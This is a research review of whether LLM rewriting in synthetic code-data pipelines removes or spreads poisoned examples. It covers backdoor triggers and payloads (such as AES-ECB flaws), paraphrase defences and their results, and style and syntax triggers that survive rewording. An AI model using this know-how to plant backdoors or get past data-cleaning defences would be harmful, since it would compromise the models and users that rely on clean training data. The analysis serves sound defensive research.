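# Whether LLM rewriting removes or spreads poisoned code in synthetic training data

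## How synthetic code data is made and what a poisoned example contains

Synthetic training data is text that one language model writes to train another. Developers of code-writing models use a lot of it because skilled people take a long time to write good pairs of programming tasks and solutions, and because public source code is messy. They usually start from a smaller body of existing material, such as a list of programming tasks, a set of solved exercises, or files from public repositories. A language model, called the *rewriter*, rewords, extends or rewrites each original item, or *seed*, sometimes several times. The training examples it makes from the seeds are called *derived examples*, and they form the training set.

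Basic and Giaretta (2024), in *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, a review of research on language models and code security, describe data poisoning as an attack in which someone inserts harmful samples into a training set. They worry about it because developers gather training data from public platforms whose contents nobody has verified. In a *backdoor* attack, a type of poisoning, the trained model behaves normally until a prompt contains a feature the attacker chose beforehand.

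When an LLM rewrites a poisoned seed example, it may leave out the harmful code, because it writes new text and often nothing in the task calls for the flaw. It may also copy the code into several differently worded examples, which multiplies the poison without further effort by the attacker. Either can happen even if nobody has tampered with the rewriter. The outcome depends largely on which parts of a seed the rewriter receives, and which parts of the seed and the rewriter's output go into the final training set.

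### The parts of a poisoned example

A training example for a model that follows instructions is a pair (p, c), where p is a prompt, such as a request for a function that computes factorials, and c is the code that answers it. In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline that inserts harmful code into c. The result, c′, still computes factorials but also, for example, steals user data. The *payload* is the harmful content that the attacker wants the trained model to produce, and the *trigger* is the feature of a prompt that causes the model to produce it.

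Hossen and colleagues used two sorts of trigger. Their backdoor attack adds a fixed phrase T to the prompt and trains the model on the pair (p + T, c′). Their "clean prompt poisoning" leaves prompts unchanged and attaches c′ only to those from one category of request, so the prompt's subject is the trigger. A trigger that lies in a prompt's topic or meaning rather than in particular words is a *semantic trigger*. They then fine-tuned three code models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2), meaning they trained the finished models further on a specialised dataset. With 162 poisoned examples, 1 percent of the data, the topic-based attack reached an *attack success rate* (the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour) of 75 to 86 percent. The phrase-based attack did about as well with 0.5 percent of the data poisoned. Hossen and colleagues did not rewrite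 the examples between poisoning and training, so these figures are for poisoned examples that reach training unchanged.

The pairing of trigger and payload matters as much as either of them. If a rewriter removes an odd trigger phrase but keeps the harmful code, the payload becomes the answer to an ordinary request. The attack is then less targeted, which may or may not be an improvement. If the rewriter keeps the trigger but writes a sound answer, the derived example teaches nothing harmful and may even counteract the poison.

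A *malicious payload* is code that does harm by itself, such as by stealing credentials, while a *vulnerable payload* is code that works but contains a security flaw. An example of a vulnerable payload is a seed whose task is to write a Python function that encrypts a file with a given key, and whose answer uses the standard cipher AES in Electronic Codebook (ECB) mode. AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, and a mode is the rule for applying it to anything longer. ECB encrypts each block independently and without randomness, so, as NIST, the US standards agency, explains, anyone who compares two encrypted blocks can tell whether the original blocks were equal. This exposes repetition in the file. NIST's vulnerability database lists the use of ECB on confidential data as a severe flaw. NIST has decided to approve the mode only where its other standards specifically allow it, and a draft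 revision of NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* proposes to retire it as a way to keep data confidential.

The function still does what the task asks. It encrypts the file and decrypts it again, and it passes an ordinary test. In this seed, the trigger is the subject, file encryption, and the payload is the choice of ECB. The pairing is their appearance together in one example. There is a precedent for this flaw in *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, 2020), which showed that an attacker can teach a code autocompleter to suggest ECB by adding a few specially made files to its training corpus.

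### Where the seeds come from: Self-Instruct and Code Alpaca

The seeds of code datasets are often synthetic themselves. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written by hand, each with an instruction and one worked instance. Each prompt gave GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the hand-written set and two it had generated earlier, and the model added new ones. Separate calls then produced an input and an output for each new instruction. A new instruction entered the pool only if its word overlap with every existing one was below a threshold. The procedure yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances.

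Seeds reach the rewriter in two ways here. The calls that invent tasks include only the seeds' instructions. Each call samples six of the 175 seeds, so any one seed should appear in about one call in 29. The calls that write answers include complete seeds, with instruction, input and output, as patterns to follow. Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of seed tasks for these calls, so a flawed answer in that set would appear in the prompts repeatedly. An ECB answer there would mostly accompany tasks unrelated to encryption, and it could probably shape a new answer only when the new task involved encryption. The risk is also remote as long as a handful of researchers write the seeds themselves, though the larger datasets that grew out of those seeds are easier for an attacker to reach.

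Alpaca (2023), a model from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, was trained on 52,000 examples that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from the same 175 seeds by a simplified version of the procedure. Code Alpaca, which Sahil Chaudhary published the same year, used programming tasks as seeds instead and has 20,000 examples. Each example has an instruction and an output, and about 40 percent also have an input. This input is often code, such as an SQL query that the model is told to amend.

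### Three kinds of rewriting

Later pipelines started from these datasets or from raw source files. *WizardLM* (Xu, Sun et al., 2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which the rewriter turns a task into a harder or different one and then answers the new task from scratch. *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu et al., 2023) adapted the method to programming. *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang et al., 2023) introduced OSS-Instruct, in which the rewriter is given a few lines of real code and writes a task and a solution together. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima et al., 2025) built the SwallowCode dataset by having a model improve whole Python files in place.

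| Pipeline | Seeds | Rewriter | Output | Original seeds in the final data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct (WizardLM) | 52,000 Alpaca examples | ChatGPT | 250,000 instructions after four rounds | Yes, but with new answers |
| Code Evol-Instruct (WizardCoder) | About 20,000 Code Alpaca examples | GPT-3.5 | About 78,000 examples; best result after three rounds | Yes |
| OSS-Instruct (Magicoder) | 80,000 snippets of 1 to 15 lines | GPT-3.5 | About 75,000 examples from one call per snippet | No |
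| In-place rewriting (SwallowCode) | 24.1 million Python files, after filtering | Llama 3.3 70B | 16.1 billion tokens after two rewriting passes | No |

### Rewording the task and answering afresh

Each example consists of a task I and its answer R. In one *evolution step*, the rewriter receives the current round's task I and produces a new task I′. A second call contains only I′, and the reply becomes the new answer R′. Neither call includes R, so a payload in a seed's answer never reaches the model that writes the derived example.

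Xu and colleagues pick one of six operations at random for every task in every round. Five make the task harder: they add a constraint, deepen the question, make it more concrete, require more reasoning steps, or complicate the input with data or code. The sixth produces a new task in the same domain, preferably a rarer one. A harder version may add only 10 to 20 words per step. Some steps fail, for instance because ChatGPT judges that the new task adds nothing to the old one, or because the answer is short and contains the word "sorry". Failed tasks go back into the pool to be retried in the next round. The "sorry" rule is meant as a quality check, but it would also catch refusals, so it might well filter out a task that openly asks for malware, though it would not filter out one about encrypting files.

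For programming, Luo and colleagues used a shorter prompt with two slots, one for the task and one for the method of making it harder. They wrote five methods:

- add new constraints and requirements, in about ten additional words;
- replace a common requirement with a less common and more specific one;
- add reasoning steps, if a few logical steps would solve the original problem;
- "Provide a piece of erroneous code as a reference to increase misdirection";
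- demand better time or space complexity, though not often.

The fourth puts faulty code into the training set on purpose, with no attacker involved. The code appears in the task as a false lead, and the answer is supposed to avoid the error. How much harm the faulty code does depends on what the trained model learns to reproduce. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave the prompt zero weight when they fine-tuned GPT-3, so the model learned only to produce outputs. With this setup, a flaw in the task does damage mainly when the answer repeats it.

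After each round, Luo and colleagues merged the new examples with those from all earlier rounds and the original dataset of 20,000 seeds, fine-tuned a model, and stopped once its score on a separate set of problems fell. The seeds and the 18,800, 19,700 and 19,300 evolved examples add up to the reported total of 77,800, so about a quarter of the final mix is original data. Luo and colleagues do not mention replacing the original answers, so a poisoned answer would go into training unchanged. Xu and colleagues also merged in their seeds, but first replaced the old Alpaca answers with new ones from ChatGPT to make the comparison between models fair. This would also have removed every payload in the old answers.

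In the first round, the rewriter should receive the encryption seed's request for a file-encryption function but not its ECB code. It might add a requirement that the function handle files too large for memory, then answer the new task itself. The flaw should therefore drop out of the derived example, though the rewriter could still choose ECB itself. Of the 21 studies of model-written code that Basic and Giaretta tabulate, six report CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm. An experiment that finds ECB in derived examples therefore needs a comparison with clean seeds before it can attribute the flaw to poisoning. Otherwise it will overstate the *retention rate*, the share of examples derived from poisoned seeds that still carry the payload after one step. The original seed, with ECB in its answer, stays in a WizardCoder-style mix alongside a few evolved versions of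 the same request with fresh answers.

Flawed code can survive rewriting if it is part of the task. Suppose the seed gives a function that encrypts with ECB and asks for a version that also reports progress. In the prompt for adding constraints, Xu and colleagues tell the rewriter that it "cannot omit the non-text parts such as the table and code", and that it should keep the input as well. A rewriter that complies copies the ECB function into the new task. The model answering the task then receives the function, and the most natural answer is an amended copy that still uses ECB. The flaw is now in both the task and the answer, and the task carries it into the next round. The WizardCoder prompt has no such instruction, and Luo and colleagues do not say whether the separate input field of a Code Alpaca example goes into the prompt along with the instruction. The same seed might therefore keep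 its flaw under one version of the method and lose it under the other.

Evolution can also change an example's subject. One of Luo and colleagues' samples begins as a database query for clothes and gains conditions on brand, price and colour. Another begins as a Java class that stores students and their courses, grows into a student database with grades, and in the third round becomes a system for lending library books. A semantic trigger would survive the added conditions but not the change of subject. The encryption seed could become a task about compressing files, which would remove both the topic and the reason to use a cipher. Alternatively, the method that replaces a common requirement with a more specific one might add the name of a particular encryption mode, weak or strong.

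### Writing a new task from a snippet of code

Wei and colleagues thought the base of these datasets was too narrow, because Code Alpaca goes back to 21 seed tasks and the code version of Evol-Instruct adds only its five methods. They started instead from real software, taking between 1 and 15 consecutive lines at random from each of 80,000 files in a large collection of permissively licensed source code. Half of the files were in Python and the rest in eight other languages. The rewriter received each snippet as "inspiration" and had to return, in a single reply, a self-contained problem that included any relevant code and a correct solution.

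This method differs from Evol-Instruct in using a single reply. The seed has no answer field that could stay hidden, and the snippet is in the rewriter's context while it writes the solution. The rewriter keeps much more of some snippets than others. In one example that Wei and colleagues print, the snippet calculates the range of some cutoff values, guards against a range of zero, and looks up colours in a fixed colour scheme. The solution repeats the calculation and the guard almost word for word, but lets the caller choose the colour scheme through an argument. In another, the annotations above a Java class reappear above a class in a complete banking application. By contrast, a comment about setting degrees led to a temperature converter, and a single shell command led to a Python program. Those solutions kept only the idea, because the snippets contained hardly any code.

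In the encryption example, the seed is now a source file, and the flaw is in the line that selects ECB. The flaw can reach the rewriter only if the snippet includes that line. If all lengths from 1 to 15 lines are equally likely, the average snippet has 8 lines, so a given line of a 200-line file is included about 4 percent of the time. If the snippet includes only an import of a cryptography library, the topic may carry over without the flaw, and the rewriter picks a mode itself.

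When the snippet does contain the ECB line, several things could happen, and they are not equally bad:

- The problem asks neutrally for file encryption, and the solution uses ECB. The poisoned pairing has survived whole, in new words.
- The problem states that the function must use AES in ECB mode, because the prompt calls for all pertinent context, and the solution complies. The flaw has passed through, but the example now teaches the model to use ECB when a user asks for it, which is a much milder lesson.
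- The mode becomes an argument, as the colour scheme did. The flaw is then gone, or reduced to a bad default.
- The rewriter takes encryption as its theme and writes sound code.

Counting the derived examples that mention ECB would not distinguish between the first two. The snippets themselves do not go into the training set. When Wei and colleagues trained directly on functions from the same files, paired with their comments, they found no gain on a Python benchmark and a loss on other languages, whereas the derived examples brought large gains on both. They trained their stronger models further on about 110,000 examples from an open reproduction of Evol-Instruct, so those models were trained on data made by both routes.

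### Rewriting files in place

SwallowCode's seeds and output are both Python files, rather than tasks with answers. They are meant for pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to continue text of all kinds. Fujii and colleagues first discarded files that did not compile, which reduced the set from 41 million to 37 million. They then removed files that scored below 7 out of 10 with pylint, a program that checks for errors and breaches of coding conventions, leaving 24.1 million. Llama 3.3 then rewrote each whole file in two passes. In the first, it graded the code on ten criteria of style, suggested improvements and wrote an improved version with clearer names, type annotations, comments and error handling. In the second, it made the result self-contained, replaced inefficient algorithms, and turned code that was too simple into something "more educational and useful". The output of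 the second pass replaces the original file.

With no prompt in the data, the trigger has to be in the surrounding code, such as a function name, a comment or the imports. The first pass rewrites these. Fujii and colleagues report that models trained on the restyled code lost about 10 points on MBPP, a benchmark of Python exercises, because the models had learned tidier naming habits and their function names no longer matched those in the benchmark's tests. Renaming this thorough should weaken an attack that depends on an unusual name.

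Fujii and colleagues say, though, that the first pass preserves the program's meaning, and the choice of cipher mode is part of that meaning. None of the criteria in either pass concerns security, and Fujii and colleagues list insecure coding patterns among the dataset's remaining risks. An ECB function compiles, breaks no style rules and runs correctly. It is also short because ECB needs no random starting value, which fits the second pass's instruction to avoid redundant operations. Of the pipelines described here, this is the one in which ECB should survive most often. Rewriting might even strengthen the link between a programmer's request and the insecure code by giving a bare function with a cryptic name a clear title and a description such as "encrypts a file with AES". That description resembles what a programmer will later type, and it hides the flaw better than no description at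 all.

Rewriting could still remove the insecure encryption mode in two ways. The rewriter may correct the mode without being asked, and a stronger model than Llama 3.3 might do so more often. The second pass may also treat a small encryption helper as too simple and write a larger program around it or in its place. That pass lengthened its input from an average of 548 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 835, so the rewriter adds a good deal of its own code.

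A malicious payload would probably be less likely than weak cryptography to survive rewriting. Code that copies a password to an outside server is not needed for encryption, so a rewriter told to remove redundant operations and outside dependencies might delete it even without detecting the theft. If so, in-place rewriting should retain weak cryptography at a clearly higher rate than credential theft. Under Evol-Instruct, the two rates should hardly differ when the payload is in the answer, since the rewriter receives neither kind of code.

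## Experiments that paraphrase poisoned text before training

Researchers have mostly tested rewriting on ordinary text and on the simplest kind of trigger, a rare word or odd phrase that the attacker inserts into a prompt. Paraphrasing should remove such a trigger because the trigger adds nothing to the meaning. But the payload is usually part of the meaning, so a faithful paraphrase will usually keep it.

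### From deleting odd words to paraphrasing the training set

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) deletes suspicious words from a sentence before it reaches a possibly backdoored model. It uses the language model GPT-2 to measure the sentence's perplexity, which is high when GPT-2 assigns the text a low probability, then measures it again with each word left out in turn. If p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ the perplexity without word i, the word's suspicion score is fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ. ONION deletes any word whose score exceeds a threshold.

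Across five attacks on text classifiers, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. Results from one attack, on sentences from film reviews, suggest that the defense works by removing the trigger word. The attack succeeded on all 222 test sentences in which ONION missed the trigger, however many other words it had deleted, but on only 18 percent of the 690 sentences from which ONION had removed it. Part of that 18 percent is ordinary error, because an attack counts as successful whenever the classifier assigns the sentence to the attacker's chosen class, and a clean classifier sometimes does so by mistake.

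ONION works only if the trigger looks odd. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it against newer attacks on language models. ONION reduced one attack's success rate on a news dataset to between 26 and 50 percent, but an attack called Sleeper, whose trigger is a short phrase of ordinary words, stayed at 100 percent. GPT-2, which ONION uses to detect odd text, is poorly suited to source code, so *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced it with CodeGPT, a similar model trained on code.

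In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) reworded whole test sentences by using Google's translator to turn them into Chinese and back. On film reviews, with the widely used classifier BERT, this cut the success rate of an attack with rare trigger words from 100 to 50 percent, and that of one inserting a whole sentence from 100 to 54 percent. The success rate of an attack whose trigger was a grammatical pattern fell only from 98 to 92 percent. Accuracy on clean text dropped by 6 to 10 points, so Qi and colleagues considered the defence impractical.

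Both methods clean the prompts that a finished model receives. In a synthetic-data pipeline, the rewriter instead changes the training data, and the attacker's later prompt arrives with its trigger intact. The nearest early precedent is *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta and Krishna, 2023). In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only texts that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. Such attacks need many poisoned examples. Gupta and Krishna needed almost 3,000 of about 60,000 for film reviews, and 1,500 of about 390,000 for MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another.

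They then translated the training texts into French and back before training a BERT classifier. The attack success rate fell from 100 percent to 35.2 percent on film reviews and 13.4 percent on MNLI. Accuracy fell from 95.3 to 87.4 percent on film reviews and from 84.3 to 82.1 percent on MNLI. Neither attack rate could have reached zero, because even a clean model makes some errors. The best defence in their comparison, which trains many classifiers on separate slices of the data and combines their votes, still left attack rates of 13.3 and 10.2 percent. The MNLI model trained on translated text may therefore be almost clean, but the film-review model clearly is not.

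It is less certain how much of this drop came from paraphrasing the training data. Paraphrasing only the test inputs had already cut attack success to 42.2 and 22.5 percent. Gupta and Krishna write that in the training variant, the training data "also" goes through the paraphraser, which suggests that they paraphrased the test inputs in both variants. If so, paraphrasing the training set lowered success by a further 7 and 9 points, and the effect of paraphrasing the training set alone, which is what matters for a pipeline, is unknown.

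In the same comparison, ONION cut accuracy on film reviews from 95.3 to 56.2 percent, little better than guessing between two classes. Gupta and Krishna attribute the difference from the original ONION results to the longer triggers used in those experiments. But Qi and colleagues also inserted a single word into film-review sentences in the original experiments, so trigger length cannot be the whole explanation.

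Later work with language models fits the same account of what a paraphrase removes. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* reports that one injected token that correlates with a label could dominate a model's predictions after fine-tuning that used little compute, and it proposes paraphrasing as the remedy. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024), GPT-4 paraphrased poisoned examples of the kind users put in a prompt for the model to imitate. This neutralised strings of gibberish at the end of the examples but largely preserved the effect of swapped synonyms, which read like normal text. The account does not cover triggers that lie in style, because a paraphraser cannot remove its own style, as *ParaFuzz* (2023) points out. Nor does it cover the kind of poisoning in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that can survive filtering and rewording of the data.

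### Rewriting instruction data before fine-tuning

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) ran an experiment much closer to a synthetic-data pipeline, in which one language model rewrote every training example and other language models then trained on the result. For each of five known backdoor attacks, they used 800 examples, half of them poisoned. One attack puts a made-up word at a random place in the instruction, two put a short phrase at the beginning, a fourth chooses among several triggers, and the fifth uses all of those triggers at once in different positions. The attacks aim to make a model that normally refuses harmful requests answer them when the trigger appears. The attack success rate is the share of triggered requests that the model does not refuse.

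The rewriter was a model with 8 billion parameters that had lost its tendency to refuse, so it would edit harmful text. Halloran and Bhatt compared four ways of prompting it. The first prompt asks for a paraphrase. The second, Dynamic Prompt Rewriting, comes from work on attacks against AI agents and asks for text that is secure and relevant to the task. The third tells the rewriter that an attacker has tampered with the query and asks it to rephrase the query briefly, without the malicious intent and without refusing. The fourth adds three harmless examples to the third prompt. A search program picks these from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, because they resemble the text to be rewritten. Halloran and Bhatt call the third method *closed-book* and the fourth *open-book* rewriting.

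The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the five attacks.

| Treatment of the training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 68.7 | 74.6 |
| Plain paraphrase | 50.3 | 47.0 | 37.7 | 29.1 | 41.0 |
| Dynamic Prompt Rewriting | 53.9 | 54.4 | 34.7 | 28.4 | 42.9 |
| Safety prompt | 45.9 | 50.8 | 35.6 | 28.5 | 40.2 |
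| Safety prompt and retrieved examples | 31.2 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 16.5 | 30.7 |

Plain paraphrase removes 33.6 of the 43.9 points that the best method removes, although its prompt doesn't mention safety. Telling the rewriter about the attacker removes less than one additional point on average, and for the largest model it did worse than plain paraphrase. This is consistent with the gain coming mainly from losing the trigger, which happens whether or not the rewriter is told to look for harm.

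Rewriting also compares well with defences that leave the poisoned data unchanged. Changing the training procedure left an average attack success rate of 68.6 percent. The best defence applied during text generation left a rate of 49.0 percent and made generation almost a hundred times slower. Rewriting 800 examples with retrieval took about a minute on one GPU.

The remaining 41 percent after plain paraphrase is harder to interpret. Half the data was poisoned, so a rewriter that cleaned nine examples in ten would still leave 40 bad ones among 800. This is a much harsher test than the code experiments of Hossen and colleagues, where only 0.5 to 1 percent of the data was poisoned. Even without its trigger, a harmful request with a compliant answer teaches the model to comply with harmful requests in general. Halloran and Bhatt report results only for prompts that contain the trigger, so their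 measure cannot separate a surviving backdoor from a generally laxer model. They also do not say whether the rewriter handled the answers or only the instructions, and the safety prompt refers only to a "query". Because they average over the attacks, it is also unclear whether the ordinary-looking phrases survived more often than the made-up word.

To see whether rewriting damages useful data, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, a clean set of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the same four models on the result. Average scores on seven benchmarks ranged from 0.8 points lower to 8.1 points higher than with the original data. The rewriters therefore kept most of what the models needed to learn from, which means they can also keep harmful content they do not recognise.

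### The theorem about retrieved examples

Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that retrieved examples must help. They assume that a hidden variable, either benign (B) or malicious (M), governs what the rewriter writes. The closed-book context c⁻ contains the system prompt s and the text x to be rewritten, and the open-book context c⁺ adds retrieved examples b. The theorem states that p(B | c⁺) > p(B | c⁻), meaning that the retrieved examples make the benign state more probable.

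The proof has two steps. First, the chance of each next word is a weighted average of what the rewriter would write in the benign state and what it would write in the malicious state. The context affects only the weights. Second, Bayes' rule gives the new odds of the benign state:

odds of B given c⁺ = [p(b | B) / p(b | M)] × odds of B given c⁻

Because the examples come from a benign collection, Halloran and Bhatt assume the ratio in brackets is greater than 1. If the odds were 1 to 4 (a probability of 20 percent) and the ratio were 3, the new odds would be 3 to 4 (a probability of about 43 percent).

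The ratio is wrong because it omits the text x, which is already part of the context. Bayes' rule requires p(b | B, x) / p(b | M, x), which compares the chance of retrieving these examples under each state, given the text. Dropping x is valid only if the examples are independent of the text once the state is known, and they are not, because the search program picks examples that resemble the text. With a fixed collection and a nearest-neighbour search, x completely determines b, so the same examples come up whether x is benign or malicious. The correct ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the probability in the example stays at 20 percent.

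If the theorem's hidden variable is read as the rewriter's own disposition, the inequality is a guess about how a particular model behaves and does not follow from the examples being benign. One could still defend the theorem on this reading, since the rewriter has no information about how the search program chose the examples, and harmless examples might well push it towards harmless writing. But a request for help with a burglary might retrieve innocent questions about locks, and it is not obvious that a model would treat these as a sign of good intent.

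The argument has two smaller gaps. In the proof, the context affects only the weights, so the rewriter cannot imitate the wording of the retrieved examples, although Halloran and Bhatt themselves credit the examples with showing it safe phrasing. Their second theorem is that open-book outputs are strictly more likely to be benign. They calculate the gain by multiplying the increase in the benign state's probability by the difference between how often the rewriter produces benign text in the benign state and how often it does so in the malicious state. They prove only that this difference is not negative, and if it were zero, retrieval would not make benign outputs more likely.

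Adding retrieval to the safety prompt worked better than the prompt alone on all four models. The experiments used one rewriter and one collection of examples, and the result may not hold with a different collection.

### Poison without a trigger

In a second experiment, Halloran and Bhatt tested an attack without a trigger. Their training set had 5,000 examples, of which 98 percent were harmless text-completion tasks and 2 percent (100 examples) were harmful requests worded as attempts to get round a model's safeguards, paired with compliant answers. They fine-tuned the same four models on this set and tested them on 323 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with a separate model scoring the answers. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

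| Model | Before fine-tuning | Poisoned, no defence | Plain paraphrase | Dynamic Prompt Rewriting | Safety prompt | Safety prompt and retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.7 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 35.1 | 54.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.2 | 70.9 | 58.0 | 43.5 | 64.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.3 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 41.2 | 71.5 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 49.2 | 33.4 |

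Plain paraphrasing left both Llama models as compromised as they were with no defence. Across the four models, it lowered the average from 69 to 62 percent, compared with a drop of almost 34 points in the backdoor experiment. It helped less here because the poisoned examples contained no odd word for paraphrasing to remove. Their harm came from pairing a harmful request with a willing answer, and a faithful paraphrase keeps that meaning. The Qwen models did improve by 13 and 17 points, so wording probably played some part. The paraphraser may have weakened the phrases meant to get round the safeguards.

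The safety prompt's small effect is more surprising, because the prompt explicitly asks the rewriter to remove malicious intent. Three of the four models improved by only 3 to 7 points with it, and the more general Dynamic Prompt Rewriting did better on those three. Retrieval helped much more, and no model trained on open-book rewrites exceeded 35 percent. Halloran and Bhatt attribute this to the guidance from harmless examples. A small model given three harmless texts may also imitate them and drift from the original. The method would then work because it paraphrases less faithfully, at least on harmful text.

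The repair was nearly complete for the smaller Qwen model, which ended at 30.7 percent, compared with 27.2 percent before any fine-tuning. The larger Llama went from 2.1 to 33.4 percent. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so some of the remaining gap may not come from the poison. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it has no model trained only on the 4,900 harmless examples.

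### What changes when the poisoned content is code

The target behaviours in all these paraphrasing experiments are class labels or answers in ordinary language. A rewriter could in principle recognise code that steals credentials as harmful, like the requests in the last experiment, but code that encrypts a file in ECB mode does not look harmful in that way. The safety prompt in *Be Kind, Rewrite* gives false information, manipulation and propaganda as its examples of malicious intent, so a rewriter that did not notice the flaw could follow the prompt exactly and still keep the weak cipher mode. Retrieval might not help, because the nearest neighbours of an encryption function are other encryption functions, and some of those may also use ECB if nobody has checked the collection for security.

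The choice of rewriter also matters, and an 8-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that rewrote SwallowCode. A stronger model would probably recognise more harmful code, but it would also be better at preserving the program's behaviour when instructed to, so the results could change in either direction. Removing the rewriter's refusals also eliminates one way that ordinary pipelines lose poison. The WizardLM filter, for example, discards short answers that contain an apology. Halloran and Bhatt also capped each rewrite at 256 tokens. The Python files in SwallowCode were more than twice that long on average, so a similar cap would cut many of them off in the middle.

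Neither Halloran and Bhatt nor Gupta and Krishna report what share of poisoned examples remain poisoned after rewriting. They measure the trained model's attack success rate, which need not fall in proportion to that share. Their rewriters also produce one new example for each old one, so the experiments cannot test whether one poisoned seed spreads to several derived examples.

The largest difference between paraphrasing and an evolution step is the instruction given to the rewriter. A paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning, so these experiments are a fair model of in-place rewriting. An evolution step is meant to change the task, which could reverse the pattern of results. A paraphraser drops an odd phrase from the prompt and keeps a harmful answer if it is given one. An evolution step drops the old answer but might keep the odd phrase, because a rewriter that only has to add a short constraint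 can copy the rest of the task unchanged. The derived example would then pair the phrase with a new answer and work against the backdoor, as long as the task itself contained no flawed code.

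## Triggers and signals that survive rewording

Attackers can use sentence structure, writing style, the subject of a task or the layout of code as a trigger instead of an inserted word or phrase, and a rewriter then has to change more than a word to remove it. One attack spreads a faint bias over a whole dataset, and nobody yet knows what a rewriter would have to change to remove it. Most of the evidence again comes from ordinary text, but two of the attacks target models that write code.

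### Sentence structure and literary style

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues used a grammatical pattern as the trigger. They used SCPN, a neural network that paraphrases a sentence into a requested syntactic form, to make sentences open with a subordinate clause, a form that was rare in the training data. For example, "You get very excited every time you watch a tennis match" becomes "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited". They filtered out clumsy paraphrases, gave the rest the attacker's label and mixed them into the training set. The paraphrases contain only ordinary words, so a defence that deletes odd words doesn't remove the trigger.

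With 20 percent of the training set poisoned, the attack had a 98 percent success rate against BERT on film reviews. With 30 percent poisoned, the rate was 92 percent even after the victim had trained the model further on clean data. Researchers still use the attack as a standard test, for instance in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used literary style as the trigger. A style-transfer model called STRAP rewrote part of the training data in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. They trained the target model to tell ordinary sentences from restyled ones and chose the style it recognised best. The attack success rate exceeded 90 percent in almost all cases across three classification tasks and three models, even with a defence in place. *Hidden Trigger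 Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) describes another style-based attack, LISM.

The style-transfer figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve by planting examples in someone else's data, because Qi, Chen and colleagues also changed the training procedure. They trained the model to tell poisoned examples from clean ones alongside its normal task, since a style is a more abstract feature than a fixed word. An attacker who only supplies seeds cannot change how the model is trained. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) also rates triggers based on syntax or style as less effective than single words.

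STRAP's developers first ran text in many styles through a paraphraser to get neutral versions, then trained a separate model for each style to put the style back. This method can work only if ordinary paraphrasing removes much of a style. A language model rewording a request written in biblical English would probably remove much of that style too, unless it was instructed to keep the tone.

Triggers based on sentence structure may survive rewording better. Translating test sentences into Chinese and back, as described earlier, left the grammatical attack at 92 percent. But the model in that test had already learned the trigger, and translation often keeps the order of the clauses. A rewriter that rephrases a training example is freer to change the structure. In an evolution step, the outcome depends on how much the rewriter changes, since one that only appends a constraint leaves the original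 sentence intact.

### The rewriter's own style as the trigger

A language model leaves its own patterns in text it paraphrases, and an attacker can use those patterns as the trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, asked ChatGPT to rewrite about 15 percent of the training set, keeping the sentiment and approximate length but changing the expression significantly. They then changed the labels of the rewritten texts to the attacker's target. The prompt specified no grammatical form or style, so the classifier had to learn whatever distinguishes ChatGPT's prose from the human originals. The attack had an average success rate of 97 percent over five datasets.

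Li and colleagues compared this with the grammatical trigger of *Hidden Killer* and with translation into Chinese and back, which also leaves signs of machine processing in the text. The table gives the attack success rate on BERT in percent. The second number in each cell is the rate after three more rounds of training on clean data.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Sentence structure | Back-translation | ChatGPT rewrite |
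|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 19 | 98 / 82 | 84 / 47 | 90 / 56 |
| News (AG News) | 38 | 99 / 89 | 95 / 57 | 98 / 85 |
| Amazon reviews | 79 | 44 / 42 | 98 / 74 | 99 / 93 |
| Yelp reviews | 136 | 43 / 40 | 99 / 80 | 99 / 97 |

The trigger based on ChatGPT's writing habits gets stronger as texts get longer, presumably because longer texts contain more of those habits for the classifier to detect. The grammatical trigger does worse on long texts because SCPN was built for single sentences. Given an Amazon review of several sentences, SCPN produced one short clause and lost most of the content. Programming tasks often start as a single sentence, which suits a grammatical trigger, but each evolution step makes them longer.

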